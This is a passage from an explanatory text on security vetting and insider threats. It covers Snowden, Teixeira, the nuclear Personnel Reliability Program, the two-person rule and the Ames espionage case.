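Gellman seems to have been right about several of these details. The full review says in a footnote that one of Snowden's associates claimed to have seen proof of the diploma, though it adds that Snowden wrote in 2006 that he had none. It also describes the performance review incident as "manipulating the font", which is much less serious than altering an evaluation. The two sides disagree less about the Army injury than either makes it sound, because untreated shin splints can turn into stress fractures.

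Snowden says he raised his concerns with more than ten government officials. The committee found no evidence of this, but to avoid interfering with a possible trial, its staff had not interviewed him, his supervisors or his co-workers. They relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The review states that no colleague remembered him questioning the legality or morality of surveillance. Yet an earlier passage describes a colleague who remembered him saying that the government had overreached and that obtaining data from people's personal computers was illegitimate.

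The committee's claims about timing are better supported. Snowden called congressional testimony in March 2013 his "breaking point", but he had begun mass downloading eight months earlier, about two weeks after a manager rebuked him for copying a senior executive into an argument about a software update. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) describes the emphasis on such disputes as an attempt to replace moral doubt with petty grievance. Snowden accepted that the reprimand had happened, and The Washington Times (2016) quoted him as saying that it "doesn't say good things" about using proper channels at the NSA. He could have acted from both grievance and principle, so the sequence of events does not settle his motive.

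### Betrayer or whistleblower

In September 2016, the members of the House Intelligence Committee wrote to Obama that Snowden was a criminal and not a whistleblower, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Snowden Aftermath*. They argue that he broke a promise on which everyone's safety depended. Most of the documents he took concerned military and intelligence work with no bearing on Americans' privacy. The committee cites a Defense Department review that found 13 high-risk issues, eight of them involving military capabilities that could endanger troops if Russia or China had the information. The committee also says he has been in contact with Russian intelligence since he reached Moscow. The members add that one contractor has no right to overrule elected officials about what should be secret.

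Snowden's defenders reply that those officials had hidden something the public was entitled to judge. The first story revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Three months earlier, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had told a Senate hearing that the agency did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the telephone program, and Congress voted to end the bulk collection. Based on the committee's count of the documents Snowden took, journalists had published or cited less than 0.1 per cent of them by August 2016.

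The two sides also disagree about the official channels for complaints. Under a 1998 law, contractors could take classified complaints to the intelligence committees. The House committee admits that the law did not expressly forbid retaliation, but argues that Defense Department rules would have protected Snowden. emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI's Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?* quotes Patrick Eddington, a critic of the agencies, who said that in 2012 the same committee killed a proposal to protect intelligence contractors. Congress passed stronger protections for them in January 2018. Even with protection, Snowden would have been complaining about the telephone program to committees that already knew of it.

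The committee also faults him for fleeing, because civil disobedience traditionally means accepting the legal consequences. That objection has some force, but judges have generally not let Espionage Act defendants argue that a disclosure served the public. He could have expected a long sentence and little chance to defend his reasons in court. A stronger criticism is that he took so much. Someone concerned about domestic surveillance can make that case without copying files on foreign military operations.

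### What a loyalty check should conclude

An adjudicator does not have to settle this argument, because Snowden broke the rules for protecting information whatever his motives. An adjudicator who believed that the country was better off for what he revealed could still refuse him a new clearance.

People who have strong principles and have leaked nothing are harder to judge. Federal employees swear to support the Constitution, not an agency or its director. Someone who would refuse an unlawful order is loyal to the Constitution, and agencies need such people. If vetting treated dissent as a warning sign, it would remove many of them and teach the rest to keep quiet. It would also make it too easy for conformists to pass. Ana Montes criticised American policy, but that would not have set her apart, because many loyal colleagues did the same.

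Past conduct is a better guide than opinion. An investigator could ask what Reyes did the last time she thought her employer was wrong, and whether she used the available channels and accepted an answer she disliked. But a person may follow every rule until she learns a secret she finds intolerable, and neither she nor the investigator can know beforehand what she will do then. An agency can reduce that risk with a complaints process that employees have reason to trust.

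### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in an Air National Guard intelligence unit on Cape Cod, held a Top Secret clearance because he helped maintain a classified network. He shared intelligence on Discord, much of it about the war in Ukraine, and did not claim to be exposing wrongdoing. The material spread to public sites, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

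The Air Force Inspector General's report, released in December 2023, shows that his colleagues had noticed his behavior. In September 2022 one of them saw him taking notes from intelligence reports, and supervisors told him to stop. In late October he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and supervisors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 a master sergeant again saw him reading material unrelated to his job.

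The security officials never received a full account of any of this. The inspector general found that three people in the unit understood their duty to report and deliberately did not. Some members feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had reported what they knew, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed the wing's commander.

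In Snowden's case, by contrast, the NSA lacked information in 2009 that the CIA had, and a working database alert or a more diligent investigator could have supplied it. Teixeira's supervisors had the information. More monitoring software would have given them further reasons to report him, but they had already decided not to. However, nobody had told the unit about potential concerns from his clearance investigation, and the inspector general thought that knowing of them might have led the unit to act sooner.

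Supervisors may be reluctant to suspect someone they know, and they may also fear that the agency will overreact to a report. If a report about note-taking can end an airman's career, a decent supervisor will hesitate to make one. An agency is likely to hear about problems earlier if it responds to weak evidence by asking questions and suspends people only on stronger evidence.

### Least privilege and division of duties

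Teixeira's unit also gave him access to far more intelligence than he needed. On a three-person night shift, one technician could be alone for hours, and nobody controlled what he printed. Leaders had encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. The inspector general criticised this practice because it made colleagues unsure whether they could challenge someone who was reading intelligence.

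Following the principle of least privilege would have prevented much of this. Under that principle, every user and program should have only the privileges needed to do the job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic statement of it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. A technician can keep a server running without being able to read its documents if the agency encrypts them and gives the keys to someone else. Reyes can have the design files for her own component and no others. If she needs more files for a week, that extra access can expire when the week ends.

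Division of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. For example, one administrator might ask to copy files to a portable drive, while a second approves the request and a third reviews the log. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the idea to a lock that needs two keys, and the two-person rule for nuclear weapons works the same way. The National Insider Threat Task Force also applies the idea to monitoring, advising insider threat hubs not to tell the computer department exactly what triggers an alert, because that department employs many of the people with the widest access.

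A file that Reyes cannot open is safe from her whether she is a spy, a careless worker or a person of conscience. Access limits also avoid the base-rate problem, because they apply to everyone without treating anyone as a suspect.

Besides slowing work down, such limits are hard to maintain. Employees accumulate access as they change jobs unless somebody removes their old permissions. People also get around the rules to be helpful, as Snowden's colleagues may have done by lending him their credentials. An administrator who is supposed to check a colleague's requests may approve them without reading them.

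Least privilege also limits who can discover official misconduct. If only 20 people can see an unlawful program, and all of them helped design it, there may be nobody to complain to an inspector general. An agency that narrows access therefore has a greater need for outside overseers who can see all of its work.

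## The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

Least privilege works less well around nuclear weapons because a technician who replaces warhead parts needs physical access to the warhead. The armed forces therefore examine personnel more closely and enforce the two-person rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) classes both measures as administrative procedures that supplement the safety devices inside the weapons and the guards and fences around them.

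The Defense Department set up the PRP in the early 1960s. The detailed rules are in its manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last amended in 2022. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016) sets out the policy behind those rules and defines reliability as a combination of integrity, trustworthiness, emotional stability, professional competence and "unquestioned loyalty".

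### Who is covered

The program covers people according to what they could do to a weapon, whatever their rank.

| Position | What the person can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Reach a weapon and misuse it with technical knowledge, help to launch it, or control its codes | Missile crews, bomber pilots, warhead technicians |
| Controlled | Reach a weapon without technical knowledge, control entry to it, or guard it while armed | Crane operators, drivers, convoy escorts |
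| Not covered | None of these | Clerks and cooks in the same unit |

Technical knowledge means knowing how to alter a weapon in a way that would go unnoticed in normal operations and could arm, disable or detonate it. Access means an opportunity to tamper with a weapon. An uncertified electrician does not count as having access if a certified escort watches him and could recognise a wrong act. Commanders must keep the number of PRP positions to the minimum the mission needs and review them every year. NATO countries whose personnel have access to American weapons must run an equivalent program.

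Each military service may write separate reliability rules for guards. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), the Air Force has done so for its security forces through a program called Arming and Use of Force, which has the same essential elements as the PRP but different paperwork.

### Certification

Suppose the Air Force wants Luis Ortega, an airman, to maintain nuclear missiles in Wyoming. The position is designated critical, so he needs Top Secret eligibility, based on the kind of background investigation described earlier. A controlled position would require only Secret eligibility. A clearance alone does not qualify him for the job.

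A specially trained clinician, whom the department calls a competent medical authority, reviews Ortega's medical, dental and mental health records. The clinician decides which facts could affect his reliability and passes them to the certifying official, who is usually Ortega's commander. The certifying official reads Ortega's personnel file and any other information the base has about him, then interviews him in person. The interview cannot be part of a routine welcome briefing. Ortega must also show that he can learn the job.

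Candidates for the program also take a drug test. The Department of the Air Force allows this test up to 30 duty days after a person's first certification, so he might start work before anyone sees the result. After that, he must take at least one test every calendar year. People in designated nuclear command and control jobs can also face random polygraph tests on espionage and related subjects.

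The certifying official then decides whether Ortega is reliable. The Department of Defense calls this "an overall common sense judgment". Many of the factors, including debts, crime, alcohol and dishonesty, resemble those in the adjudicative guidelines. But an adjudicator works from a file and may never meet the applicant, while a certifying official must have enough personal contact with subordinates to keep judging them. He also needs enough certified technicians to keep the missiles working, which gives him a reason to overlook a doubtful case.

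Ortega must also have a positive attitude towards nuclear weapons duty. This is reasonable to ask of someone who may have to carry out a launch order, but it can discourage questions. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. He had said he would carry out a lawful order, so his case raises the same problem as loyalty checks that treat dissent as a warning sign.

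If Ortega's Top Secret investigation is unfinished, the certifying official can sometimes grant him interim certification based on an earlier investigation. The base then marks his entry pass, and his supervisors may not pair him with another person who has only interim certification.

### Observation and the duty to report

Certification starts what the department calls continuing evaluation. The certifying official must observe Ortega often and collect what others notice about him on and off duty. Supervisors, medical staff, police and security offices must pass on relevant information. If Ortega is away for more than 60 days on leave or deployment, the Air Force checks his records for the missing period and his commander interviews him before he returns to nuclear work.

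Department of the Air Force rules also require Ortega to tell his supervisor or commander about anything that could affect his own reliability. He must tell a clinic that he is in the program before it treats him. He must also report video sessions with a civilian therapist if the treatment could affect his reliability. He has the same duty to report anything that could affect the reliability of colleagues in the program, and staying silent can cast doubt on his own.

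A colleague who works beside Ortega every day may notice that he smells of alcohol or has stopped checking his work. This kind of observation works less well against someone who behaves normally until he acts. In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on the missile submarine USS Michigan, apparently killed three people and wounded another in Washington State before killing himself. The killings did not involve a nuclear weapon, but his job, which the Navy classed as critical, included operating equipment that launches Trident missiles. According to the news report *Navy eyes evaluations for nuclear clearances*, the PRP had found him psychologically stable, and police had found no motive for the crimes.

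### Suspension, removal and return

A certifying official who has doubts about Ortega can suspend him at once, without starting the process of removing him. Suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a year. The official must suspend him for any suspected suicidal behaviour until a mental health assessment is complete, and must at least suspend him after an alcohol-related incident, such as a drink-driving arrest.

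Removal from the program is called decertification. When a certifying official decides that someone no longer meets the standards, the official must give that person written reasons within 15 working days. A more senior reviewing official then examines the case. If the reviewing official agrees, the decision goes on the person's permanent record.

The Department of Defense requires removal for a few conditions, including severe substance use disorder, drug trafficking, failure to complete treatment for alcohol use disorder, the loss of a security clearance and having ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks. The last condition listed is the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person. In effect, a commander who no longer trusts Ortega must remove him, even without proof of misconduct. This puts safety first, as the clearance rules do when they resolve doubts in favour of national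 security. It also leaves Ortega exposed to a commander who dislikes him, and his main protection is the reviewing official, who belongs to the same chain of command.

A decertified person can return if the reason for removal no longer exists. Someone removed for alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment, strictly follow an aftercare program for a year and receive a favourable psychological evaluation. The certifying official cannot approve the return, so the request goes to the head of the service or agency, or in the Air Force to the headquarters office for nuclear policy.

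### The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program

The Energy Department, whose laboratories and plants design and build the warheads, runs a similar scheme under Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the department's *Human Reliability Program*, the scheme merged two older ones, the Personnel Security Assurance Program and the Personnel Assurance Program. It covers people with unescorted access to certain nuclear materials, facilities and programs. Its stated purpose is to identify in good time anyone whose judgement may be impaired by illness, drugs, alcohol or some other condition.

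The main difference is that Energy Department workers must be recertified every year, while Ortega's PRP certification continues for as long as he stays in the job and nobody finds a reason to end it. Recertification requires a supervisor's review, a management evaluation, a security review and a medical assessment that includes a psychological evaluation. Energy Department workers also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year.

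The two departments also treat hallucinogens differently. A 35-year-old who took LSD once at 18 and never had a flashback could qualify for the Energy Department's program, where the review mainly covers the previous five years. The Defense Department would reject him. That single use is unlikely to be dangerous in a missile technician but harmless in a warhead assembler. Neither department has much direct evidence about which rule is safer.

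In an annual evaluation, a clinician sees every worker, even if nobody has complained. This suits a stable civilian workforce whose members may handle plutonium for 30 years. The PRP relies more on daily contact within a military unit, where commanders and members change every few years.

### How many people lose certification

Herbert Abrams, a physician who studied the human side of nuclear risk, was among the first outside researchers to examine how many people the PRP removed. In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991), he argued that debate about accidental nuclear war had concentrated on superpower crises, and that the stability of the people who handle the weapons was also essential. Defense Department figures for the 1970s show how often commanders doubted that stability.

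| Reason for removal | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 1,970 | 1,365 |
| Physical or mental condition, or character trait | 1,219 | 1,289 |
| Contemptuous attitude towards authority | 722 | 885 |
| Negligence | 703 | 828 |
| Court martial or civil conviction | 345 | 350 |
| Alcohol abuse | 169 | 256 |
| Total | 5,128 | 4,973 |

The program had nearly 120,000 members in both years, so it removed a little more than 4 per cent of them annually. By 1990 it had about 66,500 members, including 1,800 civilians, according to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), and GAO expected further cuts as the arsenal shrank. The removal rate had fallen to roughly 3 per cent by then, and drug abuse accounted for a much smaller share of removals.

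The services still report removals to the Pentagon every February, broken down by cause, including finances, sexual harassment and security violations. The Pentagon uses the reports to look for trends, but recent totals are hard to find in public documents, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether removals have risen or fallen since the Cold War.

Even a complete set of figures would be difficult to interpret, because the number of people removed depends both on how many have serious problems and on what share of them the program finds. Two forces of 10,000 people could each remove 400 and report the same rate of 4 per cent. In the first, 500 people have a disqualifying problem and commanders find 80 per cent of them, which leaves 100 unreliable people still working with nuclear weapons. In the second, which selected its people less carefully, 1,000 have such a problem and commanders find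 40 per cent, which leaves 600.

A falling removal rate is just as ambiguous. Drug removals probably fell in the 1980s partly because the armed forces greatly expanded urine testing, which discouraged some users and kept others out. But they would also have fallen if users had learned to time their drug use around the tests or switched to drugs the laboratories didn't look for.

Test results from civilian nuclear power plants show how strongly such rates depend on who is tested. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 1999* covers drug and alcohol tests of reactor workers, who are not in the PRP. The failure rate was 1.35 per cent for tests given before people received access, 0.26 per cent for random tests, and 16.3 per cent for tests given because an employer had a specific reason. A plant that tested more people on suspicion could therefore report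 a much higher overall failure rate even if no more of its workers used drugs.

The country's safety record also cannot establish how well the screening works. Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, notes that despite many accidents and close calls, no nuclear warhead has detonated by accident and nobody has launched one without authority. The PRP may be part of the reason, but so may locks, codes and luck. Lesser failures are more informative because there have been enough of them to examine.

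### Test-cheating at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana controls about a third of the country's land-based nuclear missiles. In January 2014 the Air Force suspended 34 launch officers there over cheating on proficiency tests. Officers had sent one another answers by text message. Investigators discovered the cheating during an inquiry into drug use by officers, according to an opinion article that blamed complacency and boredom (Common Dreams, 2014). By the end of the month the Air Force had identified 92 officers who had cheated or known about it, nearly half of the base's launch officers. In March it removed nine commanders, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned.

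The PRP applied to all launch officers because they hold critical positions. The rules in force were those of a 2006 regulation, which the current manual has replaced. Cheating is a reason to doubt someone's reliability because it is dishonest, and the officers had a duty to report colleagues whose conduct raised such doubts. Dozens of officers therefore failed in this duty at the same time, and the commanders who were supposed to observe them closely either did not know or did not act.

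The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders held any score below 100 against an officer and used scores to decide promotions. An officer who reported a friend could end the friend's career over a test that most officers could have passed honestly. The scandal is strong evidence that peer reporting breaks down when a whole group shares the misconduct. It is weak evidence that the crews were incompetent, since the great majority of launch officers passed when the Air Force retested them, and it is no evidence that any of them would have launched a missile without orders. The Air Force later made the monthly tests pass or fail, which removed much of the reason to cheat.

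### LSD at F. E. Warren

In March 2016 investigators uncovered a group of airmen using drugs in the force that guarded the missiles at another base, F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The airmen had bought, shared and taken LSD off duty, and some had also used cocaine and other drugs. The Air Force disciplined 14 people, and courts martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. Prosecutors did not accuse them of taking it on duty.

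The airmen were guards, so either the PRP's rules or the Air Force's separate rules for armed security forces applied to them. The Department of Defense requires guard programs to meet the same reliability standards as the PRP. LSD is the best-known drug that can cause flashbacks, and under the PRP standard, a single admitted or proven dose would have ended an airman's nuclear duties.

That strict rule had little effect because the laboratories were not testing for LSD. The military had dropped the drug from its routine urine tests in 2006 after years of very few positive results. The decision made economic sense if hardly anyone was using LSD, but it also meant that anyone who checked the testing panel could see which drug was least likely to be detected. The low rate of positive tests had again been hard to interpret. One airman's slip on social media eventually exposed the group. Its members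 had a duty to report one another, but each had broken the rules himself and would have risked his own career by reporting the others.

### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others. The FBI concluded that Ivins had sent them, but he killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not prove the spores came from his flask.

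The nuclear PRP never applied to Ivins. In 2001 the Army had no equivalent program for people who worked with dangerous germs, so he relied mainly on his security clearance and his reputation as a scientist. After the attacks, the Army introduced a Biological Personnel Reliability Program modelled on the nuclear one. Ivins worked under it for several years. The Army restricted his access to the most dangerous laboratories only after FBI agents searched his home in November 2007.

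A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later reviewed his medical records with a court's permission. It reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental illness and had told a counsellor in 2000 about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel concluded that his record should have kept him out of the laboratory, and that the Army could have obtained it because he had mentioned his treatment and signed releases. Giving commanders access to medical records helps only if someone requests them. The panel's members knew by then that the FBI considered him the killer, which makes any earlier warning look clearer than it would have at the time, but an explicit plan to poison someone would be alarming in anyone's file.

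### Why people avoid the doctor

Ivins's case supports looking more closely at people's medical histories, but this scrutiny can discourage them from seeking treatment. Winkie found that many service members wrongly believe they will lose their clearances if they get counselling. That belief has a firmer basis in the PRP, where clinicians must tell commanders about treatment that could affect reliability.

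Suppose Ortega cannot sleep after his divorce. He can say nothing and come to work tired, or he can go to the base clinic. If the doctor there prescribes a sedative that could affect his judgement, she must notify his commander immediately, and the commander may suspend him until he stops taking it. His colleagues will notice his absence, and some will have to work his shifts. The Air Force has also paid extra for some nuclear jobs since 2014, so a long suspension could cost him money.

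A strict rule can therefore leave more impaired people at work than a lenient one. In a hypothetical case, 20 technicians at a base develop insomnia. If commanders suspend only those whose work is affected, perhaps 18 will see a doctor and five will be suspended for a time. If commanders suspend everyone who asks for help, perhaps eight will see a doctor, and all eight will be suspended. The second policy suspends more people, but it leaves 12 technicians at work with insomnia that no doctor or commander knows about, compared with two under the first.

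The Air Force has relaxed its rules. An older instruction forbade commanders to lift a permanent decertification caused by drug abuse or alcohol dependency, so an airman who admitted alcoholism might never return to nuclear work. Today he can apply to return after treatment and a year of aftercare. After the Malmstrom scandal, an outside review ordered by Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel criticised inspectors for turning the program into a hunt for paperwork errors, which had made commanders afraid to use their own judgement.

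The Department of the Air Force wrote its 2024 manual partly to make those judgements simpler. Under the manual, commanders are not to decertify people merely to avoid risk, and they can end a suspension as soon as the reason for it has gone. Clinicians can describe a problem in general terms, as long as the commander learns everything relevant to the person's reliability. Airmen who have lost certification can request reconsideration themselves. When a victim of sexual assault has made a confidential report, the clinician may recommend suspension without giving the reason, so the report can stay confidential.

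It is uncertain how much these changes have reassured people. The 2024 manual repeats that removal is not a punishment, but the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993) already said almost the same thing. An airman will probably give more weight to what happened to the last colleague who asked for help than to this assurance. The Air Force could learn more by publishing how many people report treatment, how many of them are suspended, and how soon those suspended return to duty.

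### The two-person rule

The two-person rule is a safeguard in case certification and observation fail. Each person present must know enough about the task to recognise when the other does something wrong. A cook beside Ortega would not satisfy the rule because she could not tell whether he was replacing a cable or sabotaging it. Missile launch crews also work in pairs, and officers in a second launch centre must normally agree before a missile can launch.

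Suppose, for illustration, that one certified person in 1,000 is disloyal. If two people's loyalties are independent, the chance that both are disloyal is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Adding a second person would then make a disloyal team 1,000 times less likely than a single disloyal worker.

The calculation depends on the two people being independent of each other, and they seldom are. They passed the same checks, which may have the same blind spots. They may be friends, have the same grievance against a commander, or have joined the unit because one recommended the other. Statisticians measure this kind of connection with a correlation, r, which here runs from 0, when one person's loyalty tells you nothing about the other's, to 1, when both are always loyal or disloyal together. The chance that both are disloyal then becomes:

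P(both disloyal) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the chance if the two people are unconnected, and the second is the extra risk from any connection between them. The results below use p = 1/1,000. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or r for people who work with nuclear weapons.

| Correlation (r) | Chance that both are disloyal | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
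| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Same |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 91,000 | 11 times higher |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 9,900 | About 100 times higher |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times higher |

If the correlation r is 0.1, a disloyal technician's partner has about a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal too, compared with 0.1 per cent for anyone else. The extra risk comes almost entirely from the second term. Lowering r to 0.01 would cut the chance of a disloyal pair to about a ninth. An agency might do this by choosing partners from different units, even if it could not make anyone more loyal.

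The cases at Malmstrom and F. E. Warren both suggest that misconduct clusters. If Malmstrom had paired its launch officers at random, both members of nearly one crew in four would have been involved in the cheating or known about it. These figures show that people in a small, isolated unit can adopt the same bad habits, but they don't measure how much treason clusters, and treason is far more serious than cheating on a test.

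Two people can also fail together without either being disloyal. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves took members of both men's families hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part in the plot, but a court acquitted him. In a database of insider crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10 per cent were conspiracies involving more than one insider. Because this is a share of known crimes, it cannot be used as a value for r, but it is far too high for planners to treat conspiracy as impossible.

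A loyal partner can also fail to notice a wrong act. If the two partners are independent, about one pair in 500 contains exactly one disloyal person. Suppose the loyal partner misses one wrong act in 100 because he is tired or looking the other way. The chance that a pair includes a disloyal person whose wrong act goes unnoticed is then about one in 50,000, which is 20 times the chance that both are disloyal. For independent partners, inattention is therefore a greater risk than a plot.

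Dumas (2001) argues that giving a task to a group instead of an individual does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice. He lists boredom, routine, isolation and stress among the causes of unreliability in nuclear forces. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The crew flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised. Several people in turn should have checked the missiles, and each seems to have assumed that someone else had done it.

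The two-person rule is also in tension with the program's reliance on peer observation, which works best when people know each other well enough to notice a change in mood or habits. Close friends may be the most willing to cover for each other, and a technician who always works with the same partner has more time to recruit him. Rotating partners reduces that danger, but the partners then know each other less well. Many American nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Two technicians who agreed to misuse such a weapon would still need the code, which neither of them has.

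## How Ames and Hanssen spied for years while cleared

Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were counterintelligence officers, whose job is to catch foreign spies and protect America's own. Neither worked under anything like the two-person rule, so they could read secret files alone, copy them and carry them out of the building. Ames sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years and Hanssen did so on and off for more than 21, and both kept their clearances until they were arrested.

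### Ames before he became a spy

The main public account of the Ames case is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which draws heavily on a report by the CIA's inspector general.

| Date | Ames's spying | Checks on him | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–May 1962 | None | Polygraph and background investigation on joining full-time | Passed |
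| February 1983 | None | Routine background investigation | No serious alcohol problem found |
| August–November 1984 | None, but in debt | Polygraph and background investigation of his future wife | She passed |
| April–June 1985 | Sells his first secrets, then names more than ten sources | None | |
| May 1986 | Meets a Soviet contact regularly | Routine polygraph | Passed after explaining a reaction |
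| July 1986–July 1989 | Spies from Rome | None | Colleagues notice his money and drinking |
| November 1989–December 1990 | Sells secrets in Washington and abroad | Financial inquiry after a colleague's tip | Stalled |
| April 1991 | Continues | Reinvestigation and polygraph | Passed at the second session |
| 1992–February 1994 | Continues | Bank records, then FBI surveillance | Arrest |

Ames joined the CIA full-time as a clerk in 1962. During his entry polygraph, he admitted that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle. He passed. The background investigation that finished in May found nothing against him in police records, although police in Washington had arrested him for intoxication in April.

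Ames's drinking later became a pattern. CIA security staff had to help him home from a Christmas party in 1973 and caught him drunk in a compromising position with a colleague a year later. They put memos about both incidents in his security file, but his supervisors apparently never learned of them. In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train and received only a verbal reprimand.

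While posted to Mexico City from 1981 to 1983, Ames was once so drunk after a traffic accident that he did not recognise the embassy officer who came to help him. A supervisor asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse. He had one counselling session, at which he denied having a problem, and his blood tests were normal. The medical office had not asked the security office or his managers what they knew.

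The investigator who reviewed Ames in February 1983 reported that he was a social drinker who became a little too enthusiastic when he overindulged. Evidence of worse problems was scattered across a security file, an office in Mexico and the memories of his colleagues. That September he became head of the branch that protected the CIA's Soviet operations, because a former colleague remembered his good work in New York and asked for him. His new supervisors had not heard about his problems in Mexico.

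Ames had not yet betrayed anyone in 1983, so a better investigation that year would have found his heavy drinking but no espionage. It might still have prevented most of the damage by keeping him out of his new job, which gave him the identities of virtually all the CIA's Soviet sources, including those he later sold.

In Mexico, Ames had also begun a relationship with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat and paid CIA source. When he told the agency in April 1984 that he planned to marry her, it gave her a polygraph, which she passed. Investigators interviewed five of her friends and associates, some of whom said she came from a wealthy family. Nobody checked her family's finances in Colombia, so the file contained an unverified claim that Ames could later use to explain his money. Counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job because he was marrying a foreigner.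 The head of operations agreed, but Ames stayed in his job.

### The first sale and the 1986 polygraph

By early 1985 Ames had taken on more than $33,000 of debt in his divorce and owed his first wife another $12,600. On 16 April he walked into the Soviet embassy and left an envelope containing an offer to sell information for $50,000. The visit did not look suspicious, because his work included cultivating Soviet officials as possible sources. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, paid him in May.

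Ames said he had meant to stop there. But on 13 June he handed over documents identifying more than ten CIA and FBI sources. He had carried them out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that guards no longer examined packages. He betrayed the sources partly to remove people who could have told the CIA about him. The Soviet Union executed ten of the agents he betrayed.

Ames kept meeting his Soviet contact, Sergey Chuvakhin, over lunch. The rules required him to report every meeting, but by July he had stopped filing reports. The FBI asked the CIA for the missing reports two or three times, received none and did not pursue the matter.

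On 2 May 1986 Ames took his first polygraph test in ten years. The examiner asked about unauthorised foreign contacts, disclosure of classified information and financial irresponsibility. Ames reacted to a question about whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked on recruiting Soviets himself, that a recent defector might have told Moscow about him, and that he worried about being approached in Rome, his next posting. These were believable worries for someone in his job. The examiner repeated the questions, judged him truthful and called him "bright [and] direct".

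FBI specialists who studied the charts in June 1993 concluded that the examiner had never resolved this reaction. They also saw signs of deception on the questions about disclosing secrets. But by then Ames was the FBI's main suspect, and specialists find deception more easily in a man's charts when they already believe he is a spy. Several current and former polygraph examiners gave the CIA's inspector general a different explanation. They said the examiners in 1986 and 1991 had been so friendly that Ames did not fear detection, which made the charts worthless.

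The FBI and the examiners disagreed about whether Ames's polygraph charts contained enough for a more skilled reader to catch him. Either way, the CIA accepted a suspect's own explanation without testing it against other evidence. His overdue reports on Chuvakhin would have given the examiner something specific to ask about.

Ames later said that he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. Passing it, however, made him more confident. He said the KGB had never trained him to beat the test and had only told him to relax.

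### Four years of questions about money

In Rome, Ames spent so freely that colleagues talked about it, and his telephone bills reached $5,000 a month. One supervisor recalled that Ames was drunk about three times a week. The security officer there told the senior CIA officer about Ames's spending and drinking, but the story about Rosario's rich family seemed to account for the money. A subordinate searched the office database and found that Ames was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but she did not tell any senior manager.

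Ames returned to Washington in July 1989 and bought a house for $540,000 in cash. The Senate committee put his salary at less than $70,000. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) puts it at $40,000 to $50,000.

That November a CIA employee reported Ames. The employee knew that Ames had been short of money before Rome, that Rosario's family was not wealthy, and that Ames had known about the sources the agency lost in 1985. An investigator then found no record of a mortgage on the house. In January 1990 the Treasury Department told the investigator about three large cash transactions totaling just over $50,000.

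The inquiry stalled that same month because the investigator left for a two-month training course and nobody took over his work. When he came back, the CIA sent him abroad to pursue other leads. He briefly resumed investigating Ames in September and ordered a credit check, which showed nothing unusual. Credit checks are useful for finding people who cannot pay their debts, but Ames had been paying his with Soviet money.

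The same investigator had recently spent a year investigating another officer in Ames's division who lived far beyond their salary. That officer proved that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The case may have made Ames's similar story more believable, although Ames had not proved his.

By late 1990 the investigators wanted Ames reinvestigated and polygraphed, but they decided to wait for his routine test in 1991 so that he would not suspect anything. Security staff checked his account at a credit union and found that he had borrowed $25,000 towards his Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. They did not ask other banks for records, because they did not know they had the legal authority.

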